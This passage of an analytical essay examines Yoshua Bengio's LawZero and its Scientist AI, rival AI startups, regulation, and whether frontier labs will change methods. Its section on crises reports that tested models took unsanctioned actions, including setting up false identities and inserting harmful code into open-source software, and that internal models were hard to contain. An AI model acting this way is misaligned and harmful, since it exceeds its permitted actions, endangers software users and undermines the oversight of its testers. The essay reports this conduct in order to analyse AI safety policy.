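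Wiblin doubted that the method could be more capable, because if it were, companies would be investing in it. Bengio answered that companies are so absorbed in keeping up with competitors that they focus only on small changes to the current recipe. "It's not even money; it's attention," he told 80,000 Hours. His answer is close to March's explanation of why organisations explore too little. But the inventor of a poor method could give the same answer, and Bengio admitted that he had not yet published the mathematics. LawZero released it only in July 2026, so laboratories have had little time to respond.

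Wiblin also gave a reason for safety researchers to keep improving today's models. If the risk of disaster is 50% and better safeguards could reduce it to 10%, removing the last 10 percentage points would be worth only a quarter as much as removing the first 40. Bengio replied that society can both improve today's models and develop an alternative, because the alternative would cost a fraction of what companies already spend. Wiblin's conclusion depends on how well the safeguards work. If they reduced the risk only to 40%, a method that removed the rest would be worth four times as much as the safeguards.

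### LawZero in late 2026

LawZero started with $30 million, enough money to operate for about 18 months, and 15 staff (SiliconANGLE, 2025). By July 2026 it had roughly 40 staff and hoped to reach 100 within a year, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). Nvidia donated computing resources that month (LawZero, July 2026).

LawZero received its largest support in September, when Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars (LawZero, September 2026), or a little over US$200 million. In February, the two governments had named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). LawZero will open an office in Berlin and set up dedicated computing facilities in Canada, according to BetaKit's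 *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026).

Patriquin puts OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion as of March 2026, about 4,000 times the government commitment. Nvidia's sales may be a better guide to what the industry spends, since a valuation doesn't measure spending. In the quarter ending in October 2026, Nvidia sold about $200 million of data-centre equipment every four hours. Bengio thinks that hundreds of millions of dollars are enough for a proof of concept, but that training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions.

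LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with the guardrail, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). Some of LawZero's published experiments concern ordinary language models. In one, researchers altered the internal values of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and the models could identify which sentence the researchers had interfered with (LawZero). These experiments may be useful, but they aren't evidence that Scientist AI works.

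Bengio described two planned tests of the design. One would train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size, trained on the same data. The other would convert a larger model gradually, measuring honesty and capability along the way.

In early experiments, most of the open models LawZero tried scored lower on benchmarks after a little further training on any data. Bengio suspects that developers had trained the models too closely to the tests. A model converted to the new objective could therefore look less capable for reasons unrelated to that objective, much as a new method is at a disadvantage in a competency trap.

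### Bengio's letter to laboratory staff

In an open letter published in Transformer on 8 October 2026, Bengio (2026) urged researchers who put safety first to leave frontier companies. He wrote that he had once believed what he needed to believe to continue work he loved. He granted that staff who stay have far more information and resources than outsiders, but argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicted with their aim of making the next model easier to release. He said that LawZero and similar groups lacked time and people, and that LawZero had a plan to secure billions more in funding.

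If he is right that laboratories lack attention more than money, moving experienced people elsewhere is a sensible way to gain some practice with another method. LawZero would also benefit directly, since it needs researchers and engineers. But Bengio's plan relies on companies or governments to pay for a full-scale model once LawZero has shown that the method works, and a company whose most safety-minded staff had left might be slower to recognise a good result.

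### Companies looking for a successor

Investors have funded other methods. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, left Meta at the end of 2025 and started Advanced Machine Intelligence. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence. Each company raised about $1 billion in the first half of 2026 without a product to sell. Investments of that size weaken Chollet's complaint that language models had taken the money for other ideas.

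LeCun's company is working on world models, which predict how a situation will develop. The networks he favours learn from video and other physical-world data, and predict abstract features of what comes next instead of words or pixels. In the design he has advocated since 2022, a system plans by searching for actions whose predicted results best satisfy explicit objectives, which can include safety limits. The company lists controllability and safety among its aims. Explicit objectives would be easier to inspect than goals a network picked up in training. However, the world model would still be a neural network, and the safety limits would work only if its predictions were right.

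Silver wants AI to learn mainly from its own experience, through reinforcement learning, rather than from human data. In a 2025 essay, he and Richard Sutton acknowledged that moving away from human ways of thinking could make AI harder to interpret, but they thought an agent that keeps learning could notice when its behaviour worried people and change it. If this method replaced current methods, models might lose the readable reasoning they now learn from human writing.

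Jerry Tworek, once among OpenAI's strongest believers in reinforcement learning, founded Core Automation with Rohan Anil, who had helped lead the initial training of Google's Gemini. According to the Chinese technology site 机器之心 (Jiqizhixin, 2026), they reason that models improve at the tasks researchers set but stop learning once they are in use. A model can use new information in its prompt, but only while it stays there. Further training makes a lasting change, but it takes a lot of data and can erase older skills. Tworek wants to build the ability to learn into the architecture, so that a model keeps adapting after release without forgetting. The new design could still use the transformer.

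机器之心 (Jiqizhixin) presents continual learning and efficient computation as the founders' main requirements for a new design. These changes could make control harder. Tests measure a model as it was on the day of testing, so they would be less informative about one that kept changing. Anil regards written reasoning as a patch for networks that do too little computation internally, so the new design might produce less reasoning that people can read.

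LeCun's company is the only one of these three that prominently names control as a goal, and it is one of several goals. LawZero was founded for safety, and philanthropists and governments have funded it. This small sample suggests that investors are not committed to the present method. They will fund a different kind of AI if it promises more capability, but a method funded for that reason will not necessarily be easier to control.

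### What could push the laboratories to change

Lindberg considered three ways out of lock-in for reactors, and a crisis now looks the most plausible of them for AI. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during tests of hacking ability. In some of them, models tried to set up false identities online or to slip harmful code into open-source software. A source told Axios that the attack on Hugging Face in July had started a broader change in how laboratories thought about safety.

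So far the laboratories have responded with delays and stronger safeguards. OpenAI slowed its most advanced training to improve security (VandeHei and Allen, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026) and postponed Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Anthropic said that a pause was unnecessary if its own safeguards were followed.

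Concern among staff seems to have grown since then. Fortune (2026) quoted the AI researcher Marks, who said that more senior employees were more worried and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Marks thought companies carried on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Those models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

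This weakens the premise that buyers give laboratories no reason to want control. If a company cannot sell its best model because it cannot control it, a method that solved the problem would be worth whatever that model could earn. But the company can still use the model internally. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for programming and for generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions that it did not intend to release. If an uncontrollable model speeds up research, using it internally offsets some of the loss from not selling it, which weakens the incentive to change methods.

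Existing law gives developers only an indirect incentive to build controllable AI. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee AI used for high-risk purposes, such as hiring, and interpret its output. A supplier could probably meet those requirements by adding documentation and controls to an ordinary model, without making its internal workings readable. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, as The Next Web reported that month. A laboratory with a more controllable model would be less likely to face these penalties.

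The United States has no comparable federal law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would each create a regulator, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. This liability would come closest to giving developers a financial reason to keep their models under control, because they would bear costs that now fall on outsiders. Bengio favours liability for the same reason, and thinks governments could demand safety more easily if somebody had shown that a safe system can also be competitive.

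Like limits based on pretraining loss, evaluations designed for today's chatbots and agents could disadvantage a system that gives only probabilities.

### The five questions

Nobody has measured how much safer Scientist AI would be. The argument that it would be safer is mathematical, and its main assumptions are untested. The companies founded by LeCun, Silver and Tworek have not shown that their systems would be easier to control either.

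A laboratory could try Scientist AI fairly quickly, because it would keep its chips, networks and most of its data. A non-profit could run small comparisons. Learning to build useful agents without reinforcement learning would probably take much longer.

Some buyers may pay for AI they can control. Patriquin reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses caused by AI, which gives businesses a reason to pay for protection against those losses. Bengio expects early versions of Scientist AI to find customers where errors are especially damaging, and he agreed that banks and the military were natural places to start.

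With the guardrail, LawZero could gain practice without replacing existing systems, much as Android added Rust alongside its old C++ code. Governments could be patient customers, as the US Navy was for light-water reactors. But the guardrail would give LawZero more experience in predicting harm than in building the capable agents that most customers want.

The frontier laboratories are still tied to the present method. Difficulty releasing their strongest models gives them a new commercial reason to look for other methods, but their public response has been to slow down and strengthen safeguards.
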